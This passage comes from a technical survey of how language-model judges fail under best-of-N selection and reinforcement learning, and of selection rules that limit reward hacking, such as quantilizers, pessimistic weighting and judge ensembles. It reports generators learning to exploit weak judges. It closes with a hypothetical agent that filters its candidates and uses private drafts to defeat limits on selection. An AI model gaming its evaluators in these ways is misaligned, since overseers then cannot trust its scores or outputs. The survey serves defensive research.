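An example with the same detection rates shows that the two results are compatible. Suppose a weak generator is right 40% of the time and a strong one 60%, and the system submits a random accepted answer. Selection raises the weak generator's accuracy by 25 points and the strong generator's by only 4. Treating every accepted answer as correct would overestimate accuracy by 35 points with the weak generator and 36 with the strong one. The strong generator gains less and the overestimate hardly changes, which is the pattern Gao and colleagues found. These accuracies were chosen to illustrate the point, so the example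 doesn't show that their result arose this way.

A later experiment with more model sizes is broadly consistent with this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training generators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions. The judge, GPT-4o mini, gave credit for each listed criterion it judged an answer to meet, and a panel of three much stronger models supplied the gold score. Larger generators reached higher gold scores, but during training the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes.

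There is good evidence that judges miss more of a strong generator's mistakes, but only weak evidence that generator size alone causes overoptimisation to start sooner. The experiments on size used few models and one or two judges each, and they don't rule out a sudden change at higher levels of ability.

### The judge's ability or its distance from the generator

Alternatively, the gap in ability between the generator and the judge may matter more than the ability of either one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that exploitation of a judge "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", meaning the generator being trained. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The generator started slightly below the judge's level and soon overtook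 it. The judge then became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy fell while the judge's scores rose.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fifty words, the generator learned to fool it sooner. That result fits their view, but it fits equally well with the simpler view that bad judges are easy to fool, because weakening the judge both lowers its ability and widens its distance from the generator.

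Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give the idea of distance a mathematical form. They had models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it, and rated both sides on the Elo scale used in chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent would win 9% of the time. These ratings are specific to each game, and the same advantage in general ability raised them by very different amounts in different games. In debate, judges' ratings rose with general ability but debaters' ratings barely did, so the outcome depended mainly on the judge. The games involve neither best-of-N nor training, and they support the framework more than any particular claim about how judges fail under optimization pressure.

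Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two explanations by pairing different generators with different judges. The generators were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had 0.6 to 8 billion. In each of 12 pairings, Wang trained the generator on school mathematics with the judge's score as its only reward.

The judges accepted a growing share of answers in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded acceptance, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points and sometimes fell. With a Qwen judge of 3 billion parameters, acceptance of the smaller generator's answers rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With the weakest OLMo judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

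Most of the wrong solutions the judges accepted were fluent and looked ordinary. The strongest Qwen judge accepted one in which the generator correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

The judge caused the flat accuracy only in the larger generator. When Wang rewarded the generators for correct answers instead, the larger one improved by 5.4 points, but the smaller one made no detectable progress.

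To compare judges, Wang measured the rise in the false positive rate during training as a fraction of the largest possible rise. Late in training, this fraction tended to be smaller for judges with higher ranking accuracy before training, meaning those that more often scored a correct answer above a wrong one. The rank correlation was −0.69, but with only 12 pairings, the 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14.

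Wang defined the judge's lead over the generator as

lead = logit(judge's ranking accuracy) − logit(generator's accuracy)

where logit(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)). The explanation based on distance predicts that a judge with a bigger lead should hold out at least as long. In a comparison chosen in advance, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a lead of 2.40 over the smaller generator, and the 7-billion one had a lead of 1.49 over the larger generator. Yet the 3-billion judge reached the halfway mark of being fooled 3.5 times sooner. The other comparison chosen in advance went the same way.

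These results count against the simplest form of the distance explanation, but they don't settle the matter. With only two generators, the lead equals a function of the judge's ranking accuracy minus one of two constants, so the two explanations make similar predictions. Wang couldn't formally separate them for either the speed or the depth of the failure. More importantly, only one judge was smaller than its generator, and it solved the problems about as well as the generator did. The results therefore barely test the case that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge is clearly less able than the generator.

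Across model families, size was also a poor guide to how often a judge was fooled. Judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from Qwen, Llama and OLMo ended up being fooled 37%, 67% and 85% of the time by the same generator. Someone choosing a judge would learn more from measuring its errors than from comparing parameter counts.

Kenton et al. and Wang both studied training, which optimizes harder against a judge than selection does. Training makes mistakes that fool the judge more common in later samples, whereas best-of-N always draws from the same generator. In Wang's runs with the strongest Qwen judge, the larger generator had moved at least 13.5 nats in KL divergence from its starting point by the time the judge was 30% fooled. Best-of-N would need about two million candidates to move that far. KL divergence is only a rough way to compare the two methods, but the difference is large enough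 that it is unsafe to apply these failure rates to selection among 100 candidates.

### Which of a judge's errors training finds

A judge may have many blind spots that never matter because the generator doesn't write the answers that would exploit them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether this could predict the course of training. For each of 14 known kinds of worthless answer, they measured how often the generator wrote it and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product exposure:

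exposure = (rate at which the generator writes it) × (rate at which the judge accepts it)

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator against seven judges in 36 main runs. In 12 of these runs, at least one kind of worthless answer took hold. The first kind to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 runs. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six, so testing the judge alone would have predicted the wrong weakness half the time. How often the generator wrote each kind of answer was an even worse predictor on its own and was correct in only two runs.

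The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that more accurate judges are safer. One judge classified 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, and a related judge classified 93.3% correctly. On hard problems, the generator exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in one run. The more accurate judge was more likely to accept two of the worthless answers that the generator was writing, and testing the judges on ordinary answers couldn't reveal this.

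Exploitation occurred only on problems that the generator rarely solved. The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem, so it strongly reinforces a worthless answer if that is the only one to earn a reward. This may happen on a hard problem, but on an easy one several good answers earn rewards too.

Lyu and colleagues' original generator produced worthless answers of these kinds only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, and none took hold when they trained it without intervention. They therefore added such answers to an earlier stage of training, where each kind made up between 0.3% and 4% of the examples. In a second set of runs, with only two kinds added, exposure again identified which took hold first in all six cases.

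For best-of-N, the original rate is reassuring, at least if the generator hasn't already been trained against a similar judge. By the N × q bound, a sample of 100 would contain one of these answers at most about 1% of the time, so even a judge that accepted them all would select one no more often than that. Ordinary mistakes, such as the wrong sum in Wang's example, are far more common, so their exposure is much higher.

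A test of the judge therefore has to use the generator's own mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* warns that tests on a fixed set of answers may understate how often training turns up answers that fool the judge. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) makes a similar argument about systems that pass an answer through several checks, because a judge can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its generator tends to make.

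### Errors that judge and generator share

A judge is worst at catching the mistakes it would make itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from several hundred models. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

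If a judge answers the question itself and accepts any candidate that agrees, errors it shares with the generator raise its false positive rate. Suppose the judge is wrong on 70% of the questions that the generator gets wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the false positive rate is 42%. If they agreed only at the chance level of one in three, it would be 23%.

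More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers used a measure that subtracts the expected agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

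Nine models also judged other models' written answers. After allowing for accuracy, all nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. For example, Qwen2.5 72B rated 71% of the smaller 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. But on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

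The evidence is correlational, and Goel and colleagues note that proving causation would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. The evidence also comes from multiple-choice questions, where there are few ways to be wrong. On open problems, two models are less likely to reach the same wrong number by chance, though they may still share a tempting mistake such as the one that leads to 301.

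Using a judge from another family helps somewhat. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. It also reports that as models got stronger, they became less effective at checking their own work and more effective at checking work from other families. Strong judges can therefore still be useful for some strong generators, despite the trend towards shared errors.

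Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten language-model judges had an average correlation of 0.21, and the correlation was about the same whether judges came from the same company or different ones. If every pair had that correlation and the judges were equally noisy, averaging all ten would reduce the noise only as much as averaging 3.5 independent judges. Averaging more such judges could never reduce it more than averaging about 4.8 independent ones.

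Using a different kind of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with typed decision models like those that Lukassen and colleagues tested. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even with more reasoning effort. Some of these disagreements with the human graders may come from unstated conventions the graders followed, rather than from a blind spot the judges share.

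Shared blind spots matter most when a system relies on repeated checks. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers, and an answer must pass three checks. If the judge's errors were independent across checks, 0.8% of wrong answers would pass all three. If it accepts the same wrong answers every time, 20% pass. A stronger generator makes the second case more likely if more of its remaining mistakes are convincing to every judge.

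### Checking steps compared with producing them

Evidence from very difficult mathematics is more hopeful. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then among the leading models, wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and marked 58% of them correct. A step counted as correct only if it was properly justified and didn't depend on an earlier mistake.

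Each of the three models then checked its own solutions. On nearly every problem, the share of steps on which the model agreed with the mathematicians was higher than the share it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that a judge may be able to identify errors reliably even if it is less capable than the generator.

But the comparison sets a low bar. A judge that accepts every step agrees with the mathematicians on the steps that are correct, so its score equals the generator's. To beat that score, a judge only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. The models were also checking their own work, so the judges were as able as the generators rather than weaker.

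On the same benchmark, Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges and scored each on the average of its true positive and true negative rates, so a judge that accepts everything scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5% on individual steps and Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.3%. Llama's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps but caught only about 10% of wrong ones. When such a judge accepts a step, the odds that the step is correct rise by a factor of about 1.1.

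The three leading models also caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes more easily than those of the two stronger generators, in line with Zhou and colleagues' findings. Sonnet caught few of the mistakes that GPT-5 and Gemini made. The results still suggest that better judges help with strong generators, because the difference between GPT-5 and Llama as judges was very large even though all the solutions came from leading models.

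A fairly small model can judge well. The open model gpt-oss-20B, with about 20 billion parameters, scored 75.2% at judging individual steps, compared with 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. On a stricter score that penalises judges for accepting nearly everything, more reasoning raised gpt-oss-20B's result from 59.7 at its lowest reasoning setting to 70.9 at its highest. Taking the majority of up to 16 quick verdicts was hardly better than using a single one, which suggests that the quick verdicts tend to contain the same mistakes.

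## Selection rules that limit the damage

If a judge makes its worst errors on the answers it scores highest, a system can do better by not always submitting the top-scoring answer. It can choose at random among the high scorers, stop sampling early, lower the scores of strange answers, or consult a second judge. Most of these rules give up some quality when the top score is reliable, so the best rule depends on the kind of error the judge makes.

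### A random pick from the top fraction

The simplest rule is the quantilizer, which ranks the options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction, such as the top 1%. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed it in *Quantilizers*, a paper MIRI announced in November 2015. Taylor was concerned about agents that maximise a goal which leaves out something people care about. For example, an agent told only to make money on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

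To apply this to sampled answers, the system draws N candidates, keeps the k with the highest scores, and submits one of those k at random. A limit on the expected harm follows in a few steps. Suppose each answer does some amount of harm, zero or more, and that a single answer from the generator does harm H on average. The N candidates then contain a total harm of N × H on average. Each candidate has at most a 1/k chance of being the one submitted, whatever its score. Therefore

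expected harm ≤ (N/k) × H

The limit holds however bad the judge is. When the system selects from the top 1%, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of a single unselected answer, whether it draws 1,000 candidates or a million. In best-of-N, k is 1, so the limit rises with every extra candidate.

Best-of-100 has the same limit as the top-1% rule and needs only 100 candidates. If scores are normally distributed, its winner scores on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for a random pick from the top 1%. Quantilizing therefore gains little at a fixed limit and is mainly useful for making large samples safer.

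When the judge has random glitches that add 10 points to one answer in 1,000, the best-of-N winner among 3,000 candidates has an average quality of only 0.89, while a random pick from the top 30 averages about 2.4. The random pick does better because only about three of the 30 have a glitch.

If the judge has only ordinary noise, the rule lowers average quality. When noise and quality have equal variances, the judge's top choice among 1,000 candidates has an average quality of 2.29, while a random pick from its top ten averages about 1.9. The harm limit also depends on how often the generator produces harmful answers. If one answer in 50 does serious harm, a limit of 100 times that rate gives no protection because it exceeds 100%.

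### How steeply the odds should rise with the score

A quantilizer is equally likely to choose any answer in its top group. Other rules also choose at random, but favour higher scores within the group. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study soft best-of-N, which submits each candidate with probability proportional to exp(s × score). At s = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and at very large s the rule becomes ordinary best-of-N. For three candidates with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, s = 5 gives probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%. At s = 50, the first candidate is chosen 99% of the time.

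Unlike best-of-N, this rule uses the size of the scores as well as their order. An outlier score of 10 would therefore win almost every time, even at s = 5. Converting the scores to ranks first avoids this.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives a reason to prefer odds that rise more gently. Its analysis compares the system with a policy that does the task well. Coverage, C, is the average number of times as likely the good policy's answers are under that policy as under the generator, so a low value means that the generator already writes good answers fairly often. Let ε be the judge's root-mean-square error on the generator's ordinary answers, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the good policy by at most about

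C/N + ε√N

The first term is the loss from drawing too few candidates. The second is the loss from the judge's errors, and it can grow by a factor of √N if best-of-N favours the answers with the largest errors.

With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the sum is smallest at about 250 candidates, where it is 0.24. The paper proves that the best guarantee any method can offer is of the order of ε√C, which is 0.045 here. Best-of-N can't reach this in general, even with the ideal N, because N controls both how many good answers the system finds and how hard it optimises.

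The paper's alternative, inference-time pessimism, controls the two separately. The system draws N candidates and finds a cut-off c for which the weights

weight = max(score − c, 0) / β

average exactly 1. It then goes through the candidates, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and submits the first one it accepts. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.005. The cut-off is then 0.9, and the weight rises in a straight line from 0 at the cut-off to 20 at the top. No answer becomes more than about 20 times as likely as before, however many candidates the system draws. With the right β, this method achieves the best possible order of guarantee. It needs somewhat more candidates than best-of-N does at its ideal N, and the right β depends on C and ε, which nobody knows exactly.

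In experiments with the generator Phi-3-Mini and samples of up to 8,192 answers, pessimism had higher average accuracy than best-of-N in eight of 12 combinations of judge and task. The clearest gain was on school mathematics with the weak OpenAssistant judge, where best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the generator alone and pessimism raised it by 0.9%. Many of the other differences could be due to chance, and the researchers used the best β they found for each setting. With the better judges on school mathematics, best-of-N was slightly more accurate than pessimism.

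### Adjusting the rule to each question

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that neither steep nor gentle odds suit every question. Their method gives each candidate the weight

weight = (1 + (α − 1) × s × score)^(1/(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, this weighting becomes the exponential one used in soft best-of-N, and at α = 2 it is linear in the score. With s = 10, a score of 0.9 gets 55 times the weight of a score of 0.5 under the exponential weighting, but only 1.7 times under the linear one.

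The system sets α separately for each question. It scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, takes the top K of them (about √N), and compares their distances from the maximum with that of the next score down:

κ = average of ln((1 − next score) / (1 − top score))

It then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value of κ. If the top ten scores are all 0.99 and the next is 0.90, κ is 2.3. With κ₀ = 0.1, α is 1.96, so the rule is cautious. If the top ten are all 0.905 instead, α is 1.34 and the rule favours high scores more strongly.

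Hsu and colleagues call the first case heavy-tailed, meaning that many answers score close to the maximum. This differs from a judge having heavy-tailed errors. The method doesn't measure those errors, so it uses the shape of the scores to indicate where they are dangerous. Yano and colleagues object that best-of-N can keep improving even when scores have a heavy tail, as long as correct answers dominate that tail.

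In tests on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 candidates, Hsu and colleagues report that their method avoided the decline of best-of-N and reached a higher peak than the straight-line rule. But their version of the straight-line rule has no cut-off, so it selects less strongly than the original pessimism method, which may partly explain why it levelled off early. They also warn that the estimate of κ is noisy below 50 candidates and that score distributions with several peaks can distort it. A mix of correct and wrong answers could easily produce two peaks.

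### Finding the turning point with gold scores

If a team can afford gold scores for a sample of answers, it can measure how much selection is useful. HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, does this once and then uses the result for new questions. It converts judge scores to ranks u between 0 and 1 and estimates Q(u), the average gold score at each rank. Best-of-N then has the expected quality

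∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, over u from 0 to 1

and HedgeTune finds the N at which this stops rising. Suppose that Q(u) = u − 0.5u⁵⁰. Quality then rises with rank up to about the 94th percentile and falls to 0.5 at the very top. The integral is N/(N + 1) − 0.5N/(N + 50), which peaks at 0.83 with 11 candidates and is down to 0.52 with 1,000. For soft best-of-N, the method finds the s at which rank and quality are no longer correlated among the submitted answers.

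Khalaf and colleagues also tune a variant that draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the scores are evenly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the average score it achieves.

One test of tuning used 60,000 answers to one prompt and a judge that was exact except in its top few per cent, where higher scores meant lower quality. When the top 5% was reversed, tuned soft selection beat best-of-N by about 10% with around 50 or more candidates. With small trained judges, tuning found the point where quality peaked before declining. When a judge was wrong from the start, the best setting was s = 0, which ignores the judge.

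HedgeTune relies on a theorem that expected quality has at most one turning point as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. With the glitching judge, quality rises, falls and then recovers, and it would still do so if quality were capped at some high value. The theorem does hold if Q(u) changes direction at most once. Since it can fail otherwise, a team should plot the whole curve instead of trusting the first turning point it finds.

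### Stopping without gold scores

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no gold scores. After the first 32 candidates, the system fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the judge's scores. It treats the group with the higher mean as correct answers and the other as wrong ones. If the lower group has the larger spread, the system uses the fitted values to calculate N*, the number of candidates at which the highest-scoring wrong answer matches the highest-scoring correct one. It stops as soon as it has drawn at least N* candidates and submits the highest-scoring one so far.

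The table shows accuracy with a budget of 8,192 candidates. "Declining" problems are those on which best-of-N lost accuracy as N grew.

| Judge | All problems: best-of-N | All problems: stopping | Declining: N = 32 | Declining: best-of-N | Declining: stopping | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 37.3% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 37.5% | 37.6% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
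| Skywork, 8 billion | 39.5% | 39.4% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Allen Institute, 8 billion | 34.3% | 35.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

On the declining problems, the rule recovered between 29% and 44% of the accuracy lost since N = 32. One likely reason it didn't recover more is that accuracy can peak long before N*, so stopping at N* is too late. Errors in the fit may also contribute.

On problems where best-of-N keeps improving, stopping can only lose accuracy or leave it unchanged. With RAMO, the judge for which declines were most common, Yano and colleagues report no gain on those problems. With two of the Skywork judges, overall accuracy fell very slightly while accuracy on the declining problems rose, so the rule must have lowered accuracy on other problems. For the four judges in the table, stopping never lowered overall accuracy by more than 0.41 percentage points at any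 budget, so the rule is a convincing way to save computation.

The fit can also mislabel wrong answers as correct. In about 10% of the problem-generator pairs, wrong answers had both the higher mean and the larger spread. Accuracy then falls from the start as candidates are added, but the rule never stops the sampling. In 1.4% of pairs, wrong answers had the higher mean but correct ones had the larger spread, so the rule would stop when more candidates could help. Requiring a gap of at least one point between the means reduces the 1.4% to 0.4%, but it also lowers the share of pairs, from 71% to 57%, in which stopping should help.

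### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

The penalty that Yu and colleagues use acts on individual answers instead of limiting selection as a whole. It uses the prediction error of the small network described earlier, which is larger for more unusual answers, and selects by

adjusted score = judge score − λ × (prediction error)²

Training the network requires questions and sampled answers, but no labels. Computing the penalty takes about as much compute as running the judge again. The method suits a judge that is reliable on typical answers but overrates unusual ones.

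The penalty had to be fairly strong. On school mathematics with 512 candidates, it raised accuracy by about one percentage point at a weight of 0.2 and by about ten at 0.8. Full-sized networks had about half the prediction error of small ones but led to lower accuracy, 78% to 80% compared with 81% to 82%. Yu and colleagues explain that when a network also predicts unusual answers well, its prediction error can no longer be used to identify them.

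The network was trained only on school mathematics. On competition mathematics, its penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 from 8.5% to 10.1%, but ignoring the judge and choosing the most familiar answer gave 11.9%. The penalty can therefore hide the fact that using a judge lowers accuracy. It also does not catch familiar mistakes, such as a solution to the counting problem that arrives at 301, and it would mark down a correct but unusual proof.

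### Several judges and shared errors

An older defence is to use an ensemble, which combines the scores of several judges. In 2023, Coste and colleagues published *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, and Eisenstein and colleagues reported in the subtitle of *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. The more recent measurements already discussed also suggest that ensembles help only partly. In 2026, Iyengar found that taking the majority verdict of nine calls reduced false positives on science questions but not on competition mathematics, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

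A calculation shows how shared errors remove the benefit. Take judges whose noise has the same variance as quality, and let ρ be the part of that variance which all the judges share. Averaging m judges leaves a noise variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

Only the second term shrinks as m grows. The table gives the average quality of the winner among 100 candidates, in standard deviations of quality. In the last column, one judge chooses the winner, whose real quality is 1.77, and a second judge scores it.

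| Shared part of the noise (ρ) | Winner's quality, average of 2 judges | Winner's quality, average of 10 judges | Second judge's score for the first judge's winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.05 | 2.39 | 1.77 |
| 21% | 1.98 | 2.21 | 2.15 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 2.01 | 2.66 |
| 100% | 1.77 | 1.77 | 3.55 |

If the judges share half their noise variance, even an unlimited number of them does no better than two independent judges, and if they share all of it, the extra judges add nothing.

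The last column covers the held-out judge that *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends for estimating quality. When the two judges share half the noise, the held-out judge overstates the winner's quality by 0.89, so two judges that agree on a high score can both be wrong for the same reason. A team can also use the held-out judge to choose N, by raising N until that judge's average score for the winners stops rising, but an error that both judges share will keep that score rising too.

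When errors are rare and very large, taking the lowest score works better than averaging. Suppose two judges each mistakenly add 10 points to one answer in 1,000, independently. Averaging gives an affected answer a 5-point bonus, which is usually enough to rank it first. The lower score is correct unless both judges make this error on the same answer, which happens for one answer in a million.

### Which failures each rule leaves alone

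*Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends quantilizers and regularisation (a penalty for moving far from ordinary answers) for extremal Goodhart. The table also matches the other rules to kinds of Goodhart failure.

| Rule | Errors it can limit | Errors it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick from the top fraction, pessimistic weights | Extremal errors and rare, very large noise | Common mistakes, earlier edits, hostile filtering |
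| Best-of-Tails | Extremal errors, if the shape of the scores reveals them | The same |
| HedgeTune | Any decline that appears in the calibration sample | Edits or adaptation after calibration |
| Label-free stopping | Wrong answers with more variable scores, whether regressional or extremal | Wrong answers that score higher on average, earlier edits, hostile filtering |
| Penalty for unfamiliar answers | Extremal errors | Ordinary noise, familiar mistakes, edits that look normal |
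| Averaging judges | Regressional errors that the judges don't share | Shared errors of every type |
| Held-out judge | Overestimates of the winner's quality | Shared errors of every type |

None of these rules fixes causal Goodhart, because they can't undo an edit that an earlier step made to raise the score. If the generator has added a "Check" paragraph to every solution, for example, lowering N won't remove it.

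Limiting N also helps little against an agent that has already filtered the candidates. In the earlier model, the agent submits good candidates with low scores and bad ones with high scores, in equal proportions. The chance of a good result is 50% with one candidate, 25% with two and 12.5% with three. A user who cuts N from 100 to three gives up nearly all the benefit of sampling and still gets a bad answer seven times in eight. A random pick from the top half does even worse in a large sample, because the top half is almost entirely bad.

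Private drafts also keep a small N from limiting the damage. If the agent writes 50 drafts for each submission, as in the earlier example, a user who looks at only two submissions is choosing the best of 100 drafts. The harm limit for quantilizers still holds, but H is now the average harm of what the agent submits, which the agent can raise as far as it chooses.
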